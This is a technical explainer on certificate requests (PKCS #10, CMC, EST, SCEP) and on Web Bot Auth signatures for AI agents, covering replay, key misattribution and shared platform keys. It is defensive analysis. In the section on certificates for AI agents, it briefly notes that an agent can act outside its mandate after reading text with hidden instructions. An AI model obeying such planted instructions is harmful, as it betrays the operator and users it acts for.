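Enrollment over Secure Transport (EST), defined in RFC 7030, connects the two proofs through the TLS connection between the applicant and the authority, the same kind of encrypted connection that secures websites. The applicant authenticates itself over this connection and puts a value derived from it in the request before signing. If someone copies the request into a different connection, the value will be wrong. EST stores the value in the "challenge password" attribute, which PKCS #10 users already used for certificate revocation passwords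 and other systems used for login passwords. *Alternative Challenge Password Attributes for Enrollment over Secure Transport* (Pritikin and Wallace, 2016) defines a separate attribute for each of the three uses so that an authority can tell which one an applicant means.

#### Registration authorities

In CMC, a registration authority, which sits between the applicant and the certification authority, can take over both checks. It can verify a shared secret and report this to the certification authority, or state that it has seen proof of possession. The certification authority can reject a statement about possession, but it may not then challenge the applicant itself. A registration authority can also change the name or other fields after the applicant has signed the request, for example to correct an error. The applicant's signature doesn't cover these changes, so the certification authority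 has to trust the registration authority to have made them properly.

#### Revocation without the private key

CMC also covers requesters who must prove origin but can no longer prove possession. For a revocation request to hold up in a dispute, Mandel and Turner write, "a strong proof-of-origin is required". A company that has lost its private key can't sign the request, but it can instead send a secret that it registered when it obtained the certificate, if the authority's policy allows this. ACME, by contrast, requires an authority to accept a revocation request signed with the certificate's private key, whoever sent it.

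### SCEP passwords that worked for other names

The Simple Certificate Enrolment Protocol (SCEP) shows the risk of authenticating a requester without connecting the result to the requested name. Cisco sponsored the protocol, which was originally meant to give certificates to network routers. Companies later adopted it to manage employees' phones and tablets. The authority gives each device a challenge password, which the device includes in its PKCS #10 request.

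*Simple Certificate Enrollment Protocol (SCEP) does not strongly authenticate certificate requests*, a warning published in June 2012 by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a weakness in this arrangement. A user could take a password they had received legitimately and use it to obtain a certificate in the name of someone with more access, such as a network administrator, or a different type of certificate from the one intended. The signature on the request would be valid because the user had generated the key pair, and the password would be valid too, but nobody would have checked whether that password entitled the user to that name.

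Ted Shorter, who reported the problem, was most concerned about certificates that gave access to company e-mail, Wi-Fi and private networks. He cautioned in *How To Use SCEP to Secure Mobile Certificate Management* that some uses of SCEP for mobile devices were more vulnerable than others. CERT/CC gave the flaw a base severity score of 1.4 out of 10, assuming that an attacker would need a valid login, access to a neighbouring network and conditions that are hard to arrange. It listed Apple, Cisco and Microsoft among eight suppliers that were not affected, and noted that applications using SCEP took different measures to authenticate users. A company's exposure therefore depended largely on how it had set up enrolment, since some systems required no password or shared one among many users.

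CERT/CC suggested several workarounds, including manually approving requests from unknown sources, not reusing passwords, and switching to CMC or a similar protocol. A one-time password limits the damage if someone steals it, but does not solve the main problem, because a dishonest employee needs to use their own password only once. Gutmann's *Simple Certificate Enrolment Protocol*, the specification published after more than twenty years of drafts, recommends passwords that are random, short-lived and good for a single certificate, but none of these properties restricts the name in the request. Apart from newer algorithms and two optional additions, the messages are the same as in the original protocol, so a system that uses SCEP still has to restrict the name itself.

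The direct fix is to record which name each password is for. According to Microsoft, its device-management service, Intune, does this when a company uses another supplier's certification authority. Intune creates a unique challenge for the device containing the subject name and alternative names it expects in the request, then encrypts and signs the challenge and sends it to the device. The device generates its key pair and request, and sends the request and the challenge to the SCEP server, which passes both back to Intune. Intune checks its own signature, decrypts the expected names and compares them with those in the request, then tells the server whether the request is acceptable. An employee who asks for an administrator's certificate fails this comparison, and can't change the expected names without invalidating Intune's signature. Shorter's company also built a validation component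 for its own product and offered to license it to others.

CERT/CC updated its advice in March 2025 to recommend replacing SCEP with an ACME extension in which the device's security hardware supplies evidence about the device and its key.

### Vouching for a new key with an old certificate

Applicants who already have a certificate can use it to prove their identity when they request another one. In the CMC version, the applicant signs the request with the new key and the whole message containing it with the old key, so the authority gets proof of both identity and possession.

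SCEP's proof of possession is weaker for renewals. Gutmann warns that the authority processes a renewal using the old certificate and its key, and the client no longer proves that it holds the key in the new request. This allows the attack described in Note 2 of RFC 2986. Gutmann recommends no general fix and doubts whether this is a real problem for SCEP specifically, since most of the protocols that use the certificates don't defend against it either. One remedy is for the client to send the authority a message signed under the new certificate, which would also confirm that the certificate arrived.

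For keys that cannot sign a request, CMC can use an encrypted challenge. The authority encrypts a random value with the new public key, and the applicant decrypts the value and uses it to compute a keyed hash of the request. Only someone who can use the private key can recover the value. The test takes an extra exchange of messages because the authority can't encrypt the value until it has the public key.

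The statement of possession that Housley standardised in 2025 avoids the additional exchange by not requiring proof. In an ordinary PKCS #10 request, the applicant proves possession of the private key but only asserts its name. With Housley's method, an existing certificate supports the applicant's identity, and the applicant only asserts possession of the new key. One reason for this approach is the move to quantum-resistant encryption. Housley gives the example of an applicant who needs a certificate for ML-KEM, a new method of establishing shared secrets, and notes that earlier algorithms for proving possession of key-agreement keys don't support methods of this kind.

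Since the authority relies on the old certificate for proof, it has to check that certificate carefully. It must verify the signature and confirm that the old certificate chains to an authority it trusts. The names on the old certificate and in the new request should match. If they differ, the authority's published policy must describe how to establish that they belong to the same party, and the authority must reject the request if it can't establish this. Housley also advises that the old key be at least as strong as the new one.

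A false statement of possession gains the applicant little by itself. If Alice obtains a certificate for Bob's encryption key, people who use it to write to her will send messages that only Bob can read. A stolen signature key is a greater risk, because a thief could use Alice's signature key to obtain an encryption certificate in her name for the thief's own key, and then read messages meant for her. An authority that revokes a compromised signature certificate should therefore also revoke every certificate it issued based on statements signed with that key.

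### Certificates for AI agents

An operator that runs many agents can issue their certificates automatically from its own authority. Otsuka and colleagues describe SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, and SPIRE, the software that implements it. The operator first registers the properties a particular program should have. When a program requests a certificate, SPIRE checks properties such as its user account on the machine, the hash of its software image and the details of its cloud server. A certificate for the Lisbon booking agent might contain the name spiffe://exampletravel.example/booking-agent, and another program on the same machine could not get that certificate just by requesting it.

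The payments company Block uses SPIFFE in production along with related standards, according to Otsuka and colleagues. The check works well inside one organisation, where the operator knows which programs it has registered and controls the authority. But a hotel site receiving the certificate needs the public key of Example Travel's authority and evidence that Example Travel runs that authority. SPIRE's inspection of the program provides neither. The inspection also doesn't cover what the agent will do. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent with a valid certificate can still act outside its mandate, for instance after reading text that contains hidden instructions.

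A public registry could accept certificate requests from agents that deal with strangers and attach names that outsiders recognise. If it checked domains the way ACME does, it would give the hotel site a dependable link between the key and exampletravel.example, but it would also list the fraudster's hyphenated domain. To vouch for Example Travel Ltd, it would also have to check the company and connect the result to the key, for example with a secret tied to one name. Some proposals separate the kinds of name. Otsuka and colleagues mention TRAIL, a draft identifier scheme for AI agents with different types for organisations, agents and self-signed identities. A site can see from the type what sort of party the identifier is supposed to denote, but somebody still has to verify that party.

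Even a correct certificate for the company's own domain may be for a key that the company does not hold. The protocol described by Barnes and colleagues lets a client obtain authorisation for a domain in advance. Their example is a client that hosts virtual servers under many names and creates each certificate when a server starts. If Example Travel points agents.exampletravel.example at its hosting platform, the platform can answer the authority's challenge, generate the key pair and sign the PKCS #10 request. The authority will correctly issue a certificate for Example Travel's domain, but the platform will hold the private key and can sign whatever it likes with it.

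## How AI agents sign web requests, and what a site can conclude

Example Travel Ltd can tie an agent's signing key to its domain without getting a certificate for that key. With Web Bot Auth, a draft scheme for signing automated web requests, the company publishes the public key in a key directory on its website, and the agent signs its requests with the private key. The hotel site fetches the directory over an encrypted connection and uses the public key to check the signatures. That connection relies on the website's ordinary certificate, so a certification authority is still indirectly involved.

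Web Bot Auth is a restricted form of HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing parts of a web request that became RFC 9421 in February 2024. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, designed it for agents and sites that have had no previous contact. It can't rely on shared secrets, because an agent that may visit any site can't agree on a secret with each one in advance. An IETF working group adopted their draft on 1 September 2026, and the text may still change before it becomes a standard.

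### The headers and the signed text

A signed request has three additional headers, which are lines of information sent before the request's content. Signature-Agent contains the address where the sender publishes its keys. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the sender signed, along with dates and a key identifier, and Signature contains the signature itself.

Suppose the booking agent asks a hotel site, lisbonrooms.example, for the price of two nights in Lisbon. At 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026 it sends this request (with the key identifier and signature abbreviated):

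```
GET /rooms?city=lisbon&nights=2 HTTP/1.1
Host: lisbonrooms.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://exampletravel.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
   ;created=1796119200;expires=1796205600
   ;keyid="pK7...x0Q";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:dGhl...c2ln:
```

The agent does not sign these lines directly. It signs a separate text, the signature base, which it builds from the parts listed in Signature-Input:

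```
"@authority": lisbonrooms.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://exampletravel.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
   ;created=1796119200;expires=1796205600
   ;keyid="pK7...x0Q";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The first entry is the domain name of the site the agent is visiting, and the second is the sender's address. The third repeats the contents of Signature-Input, so extending the expiry date or removing an item from the list invalidates the signature. The hotel site rebuilds the same text from the request and verifies the signature against it.

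Every signature must cover the sender's address and either the site's domain name or the full address of the requested page. The draft also requires four parameters:

- *created* and *expires* are times in seconds since the start of 1970. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, which is what the example uses.
- *keyid* is a hash of the public key, so the sender cannot choose it freely.
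- *tag* is always "web-bot-auth", which lets a site ignore signatures made for other purposes. Signatures on key directories have a different tag, so nobody can pass one kind off as the other. Ristenpart and Yilek's separate hash functions serve the same purpose.

A request may contain several signatures, such as one from an agent and one from the browser it rents. A shared label, here "sig1", connects each signature to its sender's address. The draft's test examples break this rule by labeling a signature "sig2" and the matching address "agent2".

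The sender and the site must build identical text, including the punctuation. PKCS #10 relies on a single set of encoding rules, whereas each part of a web request has its own formatting rules. Engineers at SeatGeek, a ticket seller, ran into several problems when they wrote their own check for signatures from OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. Their code had to leave the query string (the part of an address after the question mark) out of the path, avoid adding a second pair of quotation marks to the sender's address, and take the order of the parts from Signature-Input. They found the mismatches by running real requests through Cloudflare's software and comparing the text it built with their own.

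### Fetching the key directory

To find the public key, the hotel site takes the address from Signature-Agent and adds a fixed path, /.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory. The file there lists public keys and may include the dates when each key is valid. The site picks the key whose hash matches the key identifier and verifies the signature. It keeps a copy of the list so it doesn't have to fetch the file for every request. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most deployments run this check on a proxy, which can share the fetched keys among all the sites behind it.

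Sites identify the sender by its address rather than its key, so Example Travel can replace its key without losing its standing with sites that already recognise it. To do this, it publishes the new key next to the old one for a while and then removes the old one. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* reproduces an early copy of OpenAI's directory, in which the only key was valid from 1 January to 8 August 2025.

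The fixed path matters because internet standards reserve it for the domain's operator. The draft also allows Signature-Agent to contain the direct address of a key file or metadata document. The sender's identifier is then that full address, and the site can't treat it as representing the whole domain, because on a website where customers can upload files, any customer could publish a key file under their own path.

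Sites must also treat a redirect as a failed fetch, so a careless redirect on Example Travel's website can't give anyone else control of its key directory, though it might let an outsider answer an ACME challenge. But a company that runs the website for Example Travel can still edit the directory.

If the directory loads and does not contain the key, the hotel site must discard any older copy that does. If the directory doesn't load, the site must keep its older copy. Otherwise a brief fault on Example Travel's web server could make its keys unusable at many sites at once. A site with no older copy should treat the request as unverified, because a failed fetch is not evidence against the sender. Meunier and Major distinguish unverified requests from invalid ones.

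The draft has no method for revoking a key. Suppose Example Travel discovers at noon that a thief has copied its private key, and removes the public key from its directory. If sites may keep a copy of the directory for a day, as in the draft's example, a site that fetched it at 11:59 may accept the thief's requests until 11:59 the next morning. Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only faster measure. Short lifetimes help against someone who has copied a signature, but a thief with the private key can make new signatures with new dates.

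### What a valid signature proves

The address in Signature-Agent is only a claim until the hotel site has fetched the directory. Any program can write "exampletravel.example" there and sign the request with a key it has just generated. The signature will verify under that key, just as a stranger's PKCS #10 request verifies even with "Example Travel Ltd" in the subject field. The draft therefore forbids sites from basing any decision on the address until they have found a key there that verifies the request. A stranger's request would fail this check because the stranger's key is not in Example Travel's directory.

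A site can still attribute a request to the wrong company if it stores all the keys it has fetched in one list and looks them up by key identifier alone. Suppose Other Travel Ltd publishes a key at othertravel.example and sends the hotel site a request with its own address in Signature-Agent. The site fetches the key and stores it. Other Travel then sends a second request, signed with the same key but with Example Travel's address in Signature-Agent. The site finds the key in its list, verifies the signature and attributes the request to Example Travel.

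Example Travel can't notice or prevent this, even by changing its keys, because the site never fetches Example Travel's directory. The draft requires sites to look up the address and the key together. A site that did so would find that it had never seen this key at exampletravel.example, fetch the directory there, and fail to find the key.

If the lookup succeeds, the hotel site knows that a holder of a key published at exampletravel.example signed the covered parts of the request. More than one party may hold that key. Several domains may also publish the same key, and a site that trusts it at one address has no reason to trust it at another. Meunier and Major forbid the shared-secret variant of HTTP Message Signatures because the site would also hold the secret and could have produced the signature itself.

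A valid signature does not prove who the operator is or that it has authority to make the request. The fraudster with the hyphenated domain can publish a directory there and sign every request correctly, then abandon the domain and register another. Meunier and Major accept this limitation because the protocol is for honest senders who want sites to recognise them.

If a signature matches a public key published at chatgpt.com, it shows that someone used the corresponding private key. To conclude that the request came from ChatGPT, a site must also assume that only OpenAI's systems can use that private key. The assumption is reasonable, but the site can't check it. Companies sometimes claim more than the signature shows. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page for website owners, checking a signature can "confirm that a request originated from ChatGPT".

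A stable address is enough for many uses, such as limiting the rate of requests, blocking a sender or grouping log entries by sender. Meunier and Major identify two uses that also need the domain name. One is matching a crawler to the rules a site has set for it by name in robots.txt. The other is reading further statements the sender has signed, which are only as trustworthy as the party making them.

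A valid signature does not show that an AI agent made the request, because an ordinary script can use the same authenticated identity, as Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness*. They propose that sites test for a language model directly by asking questions about a generated passage of text. Eight models answered 96.5% of these questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the units of text that models process) each time. A script could get past a single test by sending the question to a model and then continuing without it. Xu and Li are mainly concerned with services that scripts could flood with junk submissions, since it hardly matters whether a model took part in a hotel booking.

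### Replaying a signed request

The signature in the Lisbon example covers the hotel site's name but not the page, the type of request or its contents. Anyone who copies the three headers can attach them to a different request to the same site until 10:00 the next day.

Suppose the hotel site sends its logs to an outside company, and a dishonest employee there copies the headers from the agent's price enquiry. The employee then uses them in a request to the site's booking page for twenty nights in Lisbon. The site rebuilds the signed text from this request and gets the same lines, so the signature verifies. If Example Travel has agreed to pay for any request signed with its key, it may get the bill. Such a contract should therefore specify which parts of a request the signature must cover.

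Encryption hides the headers from anyone tapping the network, but the headers may also pass through proxies and debugging tools, where other people can read them.

A sender can limit the damage by signing more of the request:

| What the signature covers | What a copy still allows until it expires |
|---|---|
| Site name | Any request to that site |
| Site name, method and path | A request of the same type to the same page, with different details |
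| Site name, method, full address and body | The identical request again |
| The same, plus a one-time value that the site checks | Nothing, once the site has accepted the original |

The method is the type of request, such as GET to read a page or POST to submit a form. A sender can cover the query string by signing either the full address or individual values from the query string. Signing individual values is safer if a proxy between the agent and the site might reorder them, since reordering would invalidate a signature over the full address.

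To sign a request's body, which contains the details of a submitted form, an agent has to add a header with a digest of it. Meunier and Major left this optional because most automated requests only read pages and have no body. Requiring a digest would also make agents hold large uploads in memory before sending them. The body is probably the most important part for a booking agent to sign.

In August 2025, the software developer Simon Willison received a signed request from ChatGPT agent. The signature covered the site name, method, path and sender's address, but not the query string or a digest of the body. It was valid for one hour and included a one-time value, called a nonce. Unless a site kept track of the nonces it had seen, someone with a copy of the request could have reused the signature within the hour to send a different query string or body to the same page.

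A site that tracks nonces can still accept the same request twice if two copies reach different data centres at the same moment, because each may find that the nonce is new. To prevent this, the site has to check and record the nonce in a single step across all its servers. The draft lets each site decide whether to do this. According to Rijo, Cloudflare does not check for repeated nonces and advises senders to let signatures expire after about a minute. The draft's recommended maximum is 24 hours. Even in a minute, though, a script can send many requests.

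A site can also ask the agent for a new signature that includes a nonce chosen by the site. This is stronger evidence than the dates, which the signer writes. A contractor who can use Example Travel's key this week could prepare signatures dated next month, but could not predict a nonce that the hotel site has not yet generated. This requires an additional exchange of messages, a drawback that Asokan and colleagues also noted for PKCS #10.

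Patton (2025), of Cloudflare, told an IETF mailing list that he and Jonathan Hoyland were concerned that the mechanism might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed tying a signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, much as EST does for certificate requests, so that a copy sent over another connection would fail verification. The September draft does not include this, and keeps signatures independent of the connection so that they can pass through proxies. A signature tied to one connection could be checked only where that connection ends, which is often at a proxy rather than at the site.

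Checking every signature takes computing time, so a site may verify one request and give the agent a temporary pass for later ones. The pass is a bearer token, and Meunier and Major warn that it should not last longer than the original signature or permit more than it covered.

### Comparison with PKCS #10

Web Bot Auth and PKCS #10 both involve a signature, a name chosen by the requester and a separate check on that name:

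| | PKCS #10 request | Web Bot Auth |
|---|---|---|
| What the requester signs | The whole information block | Site name, sender's address and any other parts the sender chooses |
| Where the public key comes from | The request itself | The directory at the sender's address |
| Claimed name | Subject field | Address in Signature-Agent |
| Check on the name | The authority's procedure, such as domain validation | The site's fetch of the directory |
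| Proof of possession when registering the key | Compulsory self-signature | Optional signature on the directory |
| Date | None | Creation and expiry times |
| Addressee | None | The site's domain name |

The self-signature on a PKCS #10 request is more like the optional signature on the directory than like the signature on a web request. The self-signature and the directory signature both prove possession of the private key when someone registers a public key under a name. A server that signs its directory makes one signature with each listed key. Each signature covers the domain name, a digest of the file, and creation and expiry times.

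The two schemes treat this proof differently, and Note 2 of RFC 2986 helps explain why. Suppose Other Travel copies Example Travel's public key into the directory at othertravel.example, and leaves the directory unsigned because it does not have the private key. It then captures one of Example Travel's requests. To pass the request off as its own, Other Travel would have to replace exampletravel.example with its own address in Signature-Agent, which would invalidate the signature.

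Every Web Bot Auth signature must cover the sender's address, so the signed part always identifies the signer. According to Note 2, the attack is harmless when the signed part does this, so the parallel holds for this attack. The proof on the directory can safely be optional when a site fetches the directory itself, in line with Asokan and colleagues' argument about certificates.

Earlier versions of the draft allowed requests without a Signature-Agent header. A site that received such a request would have had to identify the sender from the key alone, and might have attributed the request to Other Travel. Under the current rules, the site may attribute such a request only to whoever holds the key, not to any address.

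The draft makes the proof compulsory when a site gets keys from a third party that collects and redistributes directories. The site may then attribute requests to an address only if the key comes with a valid, unexpired directory signature. But a stranger could write a directory for exampletravel.example and sign it with a newly generated key, and the signature would verify, as it does on a false PKCS #10 request. The site therefore has to trust the third party to have fetched the file from the real domain, much as it would trust a certification authority. A list of only the directories' addresses avoids this problem because the site fetches the keys itself.

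Web Bot Auth also has some protection against key substitution, because the signed text contains a hash of the public key. Ayer's method requires the attacker to work out a key from the finished text, but the attacker can't finish this text without first knowing the key. The protection works only if the site calculates the hash itself instead of relying on the label in the attacker's directory.

A larger practical difference is that the agent's price enquiry is valid for one day and only at lisbonrooms.example, whereas a PKCS #10 request has no limits on when or where it can be used. An authority checks a certificate request once, and everyone who later receives the certificate relies on that check. With Web Bot Auth, the hotel site can check both the address and the use of the private key itself. But it has no authority's statement about the company behind the domain, so it learns no more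 about Example Travel Ltd than it would from a domain-validated certificate.

### Adoption since 2025

Cloudflare published its proposal on 15 May 2025 and began accepting signatures in its programme for verified bots on 1 July, according to Rijo. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was signing requests by early August. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agents, found only one that signed its requests. On 28 August Cloudflare added a separate category for agents that act on end users' instructions, and in October it worked with Visa and Mastercard on payment schemes that use the same kind of signature.

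More large companies began signing in 2026, though often only some of their traffic. Google added an agent called Google-Agent to its documentation on 20 March and instructions for checking its signatures on 4 May, according to its *Changelog*. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that Google signs only some of the agent's requests, under the address agent.bot.goog. Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, domain records and the software's stated name.

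Meta appears to have started signing requests from its personal agent, Muse, and from its web crawler on about 12 October. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome, a bot-detection company, saw the signatures. Meta had not announced the change, and Segura described the number of signed requests as relatively small. Amazon's agent platform also signs browser traffic, with a key that belongs to the service rather than to each customer.

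Signatures have spread since the index, but they offer limited protection against impostors when an operator signs only some of its requests. Someone posing as Google-Agent can leave out the signature, and a site can't reject the request for that reason while Google itself sends unsigned ones. The site has to fall back on the IP address. Meunier and Major say that a site can learn nothing about a sender from a missing signature, not even whether the sender is automated.

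Google also suggests that sites that need to respond quickly can answer first and verify the signature afterwards, then apply any penalty to the sender's later requests. This suits a price enquiry, where a false request does the hotel site little harm. For a booking, the site should verify the signature before it accepts the order.

OpenAI has since withdrawn the product that was signing requests in 2025. Another OpenAI help page, *ChatGPT agent*, directs users to ChatGPT Work, whose Cloud browser now signs its requests under the same chatgpt.com address. Security companies still use earlier product names for this traffic. Akamai lists it as "ChatGPT Agent", and website owners who use Cloudflare have to search for "ChatGPT Operator", the name of an even older product.

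Because the address stayed the same, website owners did not have to approve OpenAI's new browser separately. But this also means a permission granted to one product can pass to another with different abilities. According to OpenAI's page for website owners, the Cloud browser could not sign in to websites or make payments at launch. In late August 2026, *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* (Voorhees, 2026) described a new feature that lets the browser use sites requiring a login. A site that had allowed the traffic because the browser could not log in would have seen no change in the signing address.

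The signing address also doesn't distinguish between OpenAI's customers. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the company that operates the agent and classes the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control what it does. According to Cloudflare's November 2026 post *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)*, this creates a problem for websites because agents act for millions of people, but the servers they visit can identify only the intermediary.

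## When a hosting platform signs for its customers

OpenAI signs requests from an agent it built, whereas a hosting platform signs for companies that bring their own agents, so the address on the signature may belong to neither the developer nor the operator. Suppose Example Travel Ltd rents its agent's browser from browserhost.example, which signs with one key for all its customers. When the Lisbon request arrives, the hotel site can verify that it came through browserhost.example, but any of the hundreds of other companies that rent browsers there could have sent it.

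### Amazon's AgentCore Browser

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out browsers for agents under the name AgentCore Browser. Each one is a copy of Chrome that runs in isolation on Amazon's machines, and the customer's agent controls it over the network. AWS signs the browser's requests only if the customer includes one setting when creating the browser:

```
browserSigning={'enabled': True}
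```

This true-or-false value is the only field listed in *BrowserSigningConfigInput*, AWS's reference page for the setting, so customers cannot supply their own key or the address of their own key directory. According to AWS's announcement of 30 October 2025, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)*, the service generates the credentials, signs the requests and registers the identity with companies that screen bots for websites.

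Signing depends on a browser extension, which works only in the browser context (a separate set of windows and cookies) that AWS provides at the start. AWS's *Troubleshoot AgentCore Browser* warns that signing stops working if the agent's code opens a new context. A customer that has turned on signing may therefore still send some unsigned requests.

According to AWS's manual, *Interact with web applications using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser*, a site checks the signature "to confirm the request comes from Amazon Bedrock AgentCore". The signature proves little more than that. It doesn't even prove that an AI agent sent the request, because a person watching the session live can take over and click through the pages.

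The hotel site may learn about the operator from a cookie or an IP address. AgentCore customers can save a browser's cookies and load them into later sessions, so if Example Travel has an account with the hotel site, its agent may arrive already logged in. The site then identifies the account by the cookie, which is a bearer token, and not by the signature. The IP address may also point to Example Travel rather than to the platform that signed the request, because customers can route the browser's traffic through their own proxy servers.

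### Amazon's plan for customer keys

AWS wrote in *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth*, the blog post that accompanied the announcement, that it intended to replace the key shared by all customers with customer-specific keys once the protocol was final.

The post explains the purpose with a fictional financial company, FinCo, whose agents collect information from its suppliers' websites. If FinCo had its own key directory, it could give its suppliers the address. A supplier could then allow FinCo's agents 100 requests a minute, forbid them to create accounts, and block all other signed agents. With a shared key, the supplier must apply the same rules to everyone who uses AgentCore.

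Rijo reported on 12 September 2026 that AgentCore still signed with a service key and that customer-specific keys were planned. The protocol was not yet final. Outsiders can separate some of the traffic, but by Amazon region rather than by customer. For example, Botcrawl, a third party, has a separate listing for the signed browsers in Amazon's Virginia region, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser (US East 1)*.

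Separate keys would also give websites many more directories to find. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) describes this as a problem that Cloudflare and AWS share, because Cloudflare would need to collect large numbers of keys from AgentCore's customers to see them individually "rather than AgentCore as a monolith". It proposes a registry, a plain list of directory addresses that anyone can publish. For example, a university could maintain a list of research crawlers that websites could import.

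Cloudflare also proposed a signature agent card, a file in which the sender gives its name, a contact address and the rate at which it expects to send requests. Senders write these cards themselves, so a card with the name "Example Travel Ltd" is no better evidence than a PKCS #10 request with that name in the subject field, unless the registry's operator has checked it. The format was still a draft in the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026).

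What the hotel site could learn from a customer-specific key depends on where the directory is. If AWS published Example Travel's key under an Amazon domain, the site could recognise the same customer from one day to the next, but would have to ask AWS or Example Travel which company it was. If the directory were at exampletravel.example, the site would learn the company's domain from the signature. AWS could hold the private key in both cases. Neither arrangement would identify the traveller who asked for the room, and Cloudflare notes that the method does not identify individual users.

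### Direct and Intermediary bots

Cloudflare's programme for verified bots originally suited crawlers, which do one job for the company that runs them. In August 2025 Cloudflare added a class called "signed agents" for traffic that did not fit this description. Lee's *The age of agents* defines them by three criteria: end users generally direct them, the platform they run on signs their requests, and they comply with Cloudflare's policy.

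Cloudflare abolished the separate class on 1 July 2026, when it introduced BotBase, which Cloudflare's *More visibility into bot traffic with BotBase and Attribution Business Insights* (2026) describes as a directory of all known bots and agents. Signed agents now count as verified bots. To keep the old distinction, Cloudflare gives every verified bot one of two labels, which Cloudflare's *Verified bots* defines as follows:

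- *Direct* means that a single operator runs the bot, and only that operator can send requests that present as this bot.
- *Intermediary* means that many different end users can operate the service. The company behind it runs the software, but a different end user initiates each action.

The hotel site can learn from the label whether one party or many can cause the key to sign, which it can't work out from a signature. browserhost.example would be an intermediary. A single company's agent would be one too if it were open to the public, as with ChatGPT agent, which Cloudflare labels an intermediary.

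Cloudflare warns that intermediaries introduce "transitive trust", meaning that a site may trust the company that runs the service without trusting everyone who uses it. Cloudflare gives verified status to the service as a whole, which must identify itself honestly and not abuse its access. A platform can meet both conditions and still have a new customer who signed up to test stolen card numbers. That customer's first request will carry the platform's signature, just as Example Travel's requests do.

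Some sites will let that request in without having decided to. AWS (2025) announced that its web firewall would by default allow bots it had verified through Web Bot Auth. Sites that use Cloudflare can look up whether a bot is an intermediary, but they can't simply write a rule for all intermediaries, because Cloudflare's new classifications are not separate fields in its custom firewall rules.

#### Forwarding information about the user

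Cloudflare is experimenting with forwarding information about the end user in a header named Forwarded, so that a site can treat an intermediary's users differently and apply its rules to the party ultimately responsible for the request. RFC 7239 defines this header for proxies. A site behind a proxy normally receives only the proxy's IP address, and the header lets the proxy pass on the original client's address. The proxy can also replace the address with a made-up label that begins with an underscore, to keep the address private.

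A hosting platform could use such a label for each of its customers. For the Lisbon booking, it might send:

```
Forwarded: for=_customer-4821
```

If customer 4821 misbehaved, the hotel site could block that customer without knowing that it is Example Travel, and still serve the platform's other customers.

The label is only the platform's statement about its customer. Example Travel has not signed it, and a dishonest platform could put 4821 on anyone's request. The platform's signature also has to cover the header that carries the label, although Web Bot Auth does not require this. Otherwise a proxy along the way could change 4821 to 4822 and the signature would still verify.

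Platforms would have to choose how long a label lasts. If customers got a new label for every session, a blocked customer could return by starting another session. If a customer kept the same label for years and on every website, sites could combine their records to track that customer.

### Two signatures from the same browsers

Cloudflare runs its own hosting platform, Browser Run, formerly called Browser Rendering. Customers use it to take screenshots, extract text from pages or give an AI agent a browser. Cloudflare's URL Scanner, a tool that inspects web addresses, also uses Browser Run's browsers.

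Cloudflare's Browser Run and URL Scanner use the same browsers but have different signatures and labels. Cloudflare lists Browser Run as an intermediary and URL Scanner as direct, each with its own key directory. Lee explained in 2025 that the difference depends on who directs the browser. Browser Run's customers direct it themselves. Members of the public can submit an address to URL Scanner, but Cloudflare directs what the browser then does, and the scanner always signs with its own identity.

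A site that receives a request signed as URL Scanner can attribute it to Cloudflare as the operator, whereas a request signed as Browser Run only shows that Cloudflare supplied the browser. The attribution to Cloudflare is reliable only if Browser Run's customers cannot get their requests signed with the scanner's key. Sites have to trust Cloudflare on this, since it runs both products and assigns the labels.

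Browser Run has another function that crawls whole websites, and Cloudflare lists this crawler under a third identity with a third directory. The crawler obeys robots.txt and can't bypass bot protection. It is still an intermediary, because customers decide what it crawls. But its separate keys let a site allow the crawler and block the general-purpose browser, so they can be useful even if they don't distinguish between customers.

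The addresses of all three directories end in workers.dev, a domain under which any customer of Cloudflare's Workers hosting service can publish. Browser Run's address includes "cloudflare-browser-rendering-085", but a stranger could register something similar, so the site needs Cloudflare's list to know that this address belongs to Cloudflare. The same problem would arise with any platform that published its keys on a domain it shared with its customers.

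Browser Run also adds identifying headers that customers can't remove. According to Cloudflare's *Automatic request headers*, one of them contains a unique identifier. The hotel site could quote this identifier in a complaint so that Cloudflare can look for the customer in its records. The browser's stated name is much less useful, because Cloudflare lets customers change it for most uses of the service.

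### Other platforms and local agents

ChatGPT's Cloud browser also signs with a shared key, but the hotel site learns more from its signature than from AgentCore's. OpenAI makes the model, builds the agent and runs the browser, so the address chatgpt.com identifies the model vendor, the developer and the platform, but not the user.

Companies that only rent out browsers can't offer this, though their advertising sometimes suggests they can. Browserbase, one of the first platforms in Cloudflare's signed-agent class, compares its signature to a passport and says it can "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents in a cryptographically secure way. It wants websites to know that a Browserbase identity "represents a trustworthy human". On a product page, it goes further and promises cryptographic proof of "who your agent is and who it represents".

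Cryptography can't establish anyone's intentions. A website may have good reason to trust Browserbase's signature if Browserbase investigates its customers carefully and expels the bad ones, but that trust depends on the investigation. A passport is also useful because a government has checked the holder's identity, but it shows the holder's name and photograph, while the hotel site does not see the names of the companies and developers that are Browserbase's customers.

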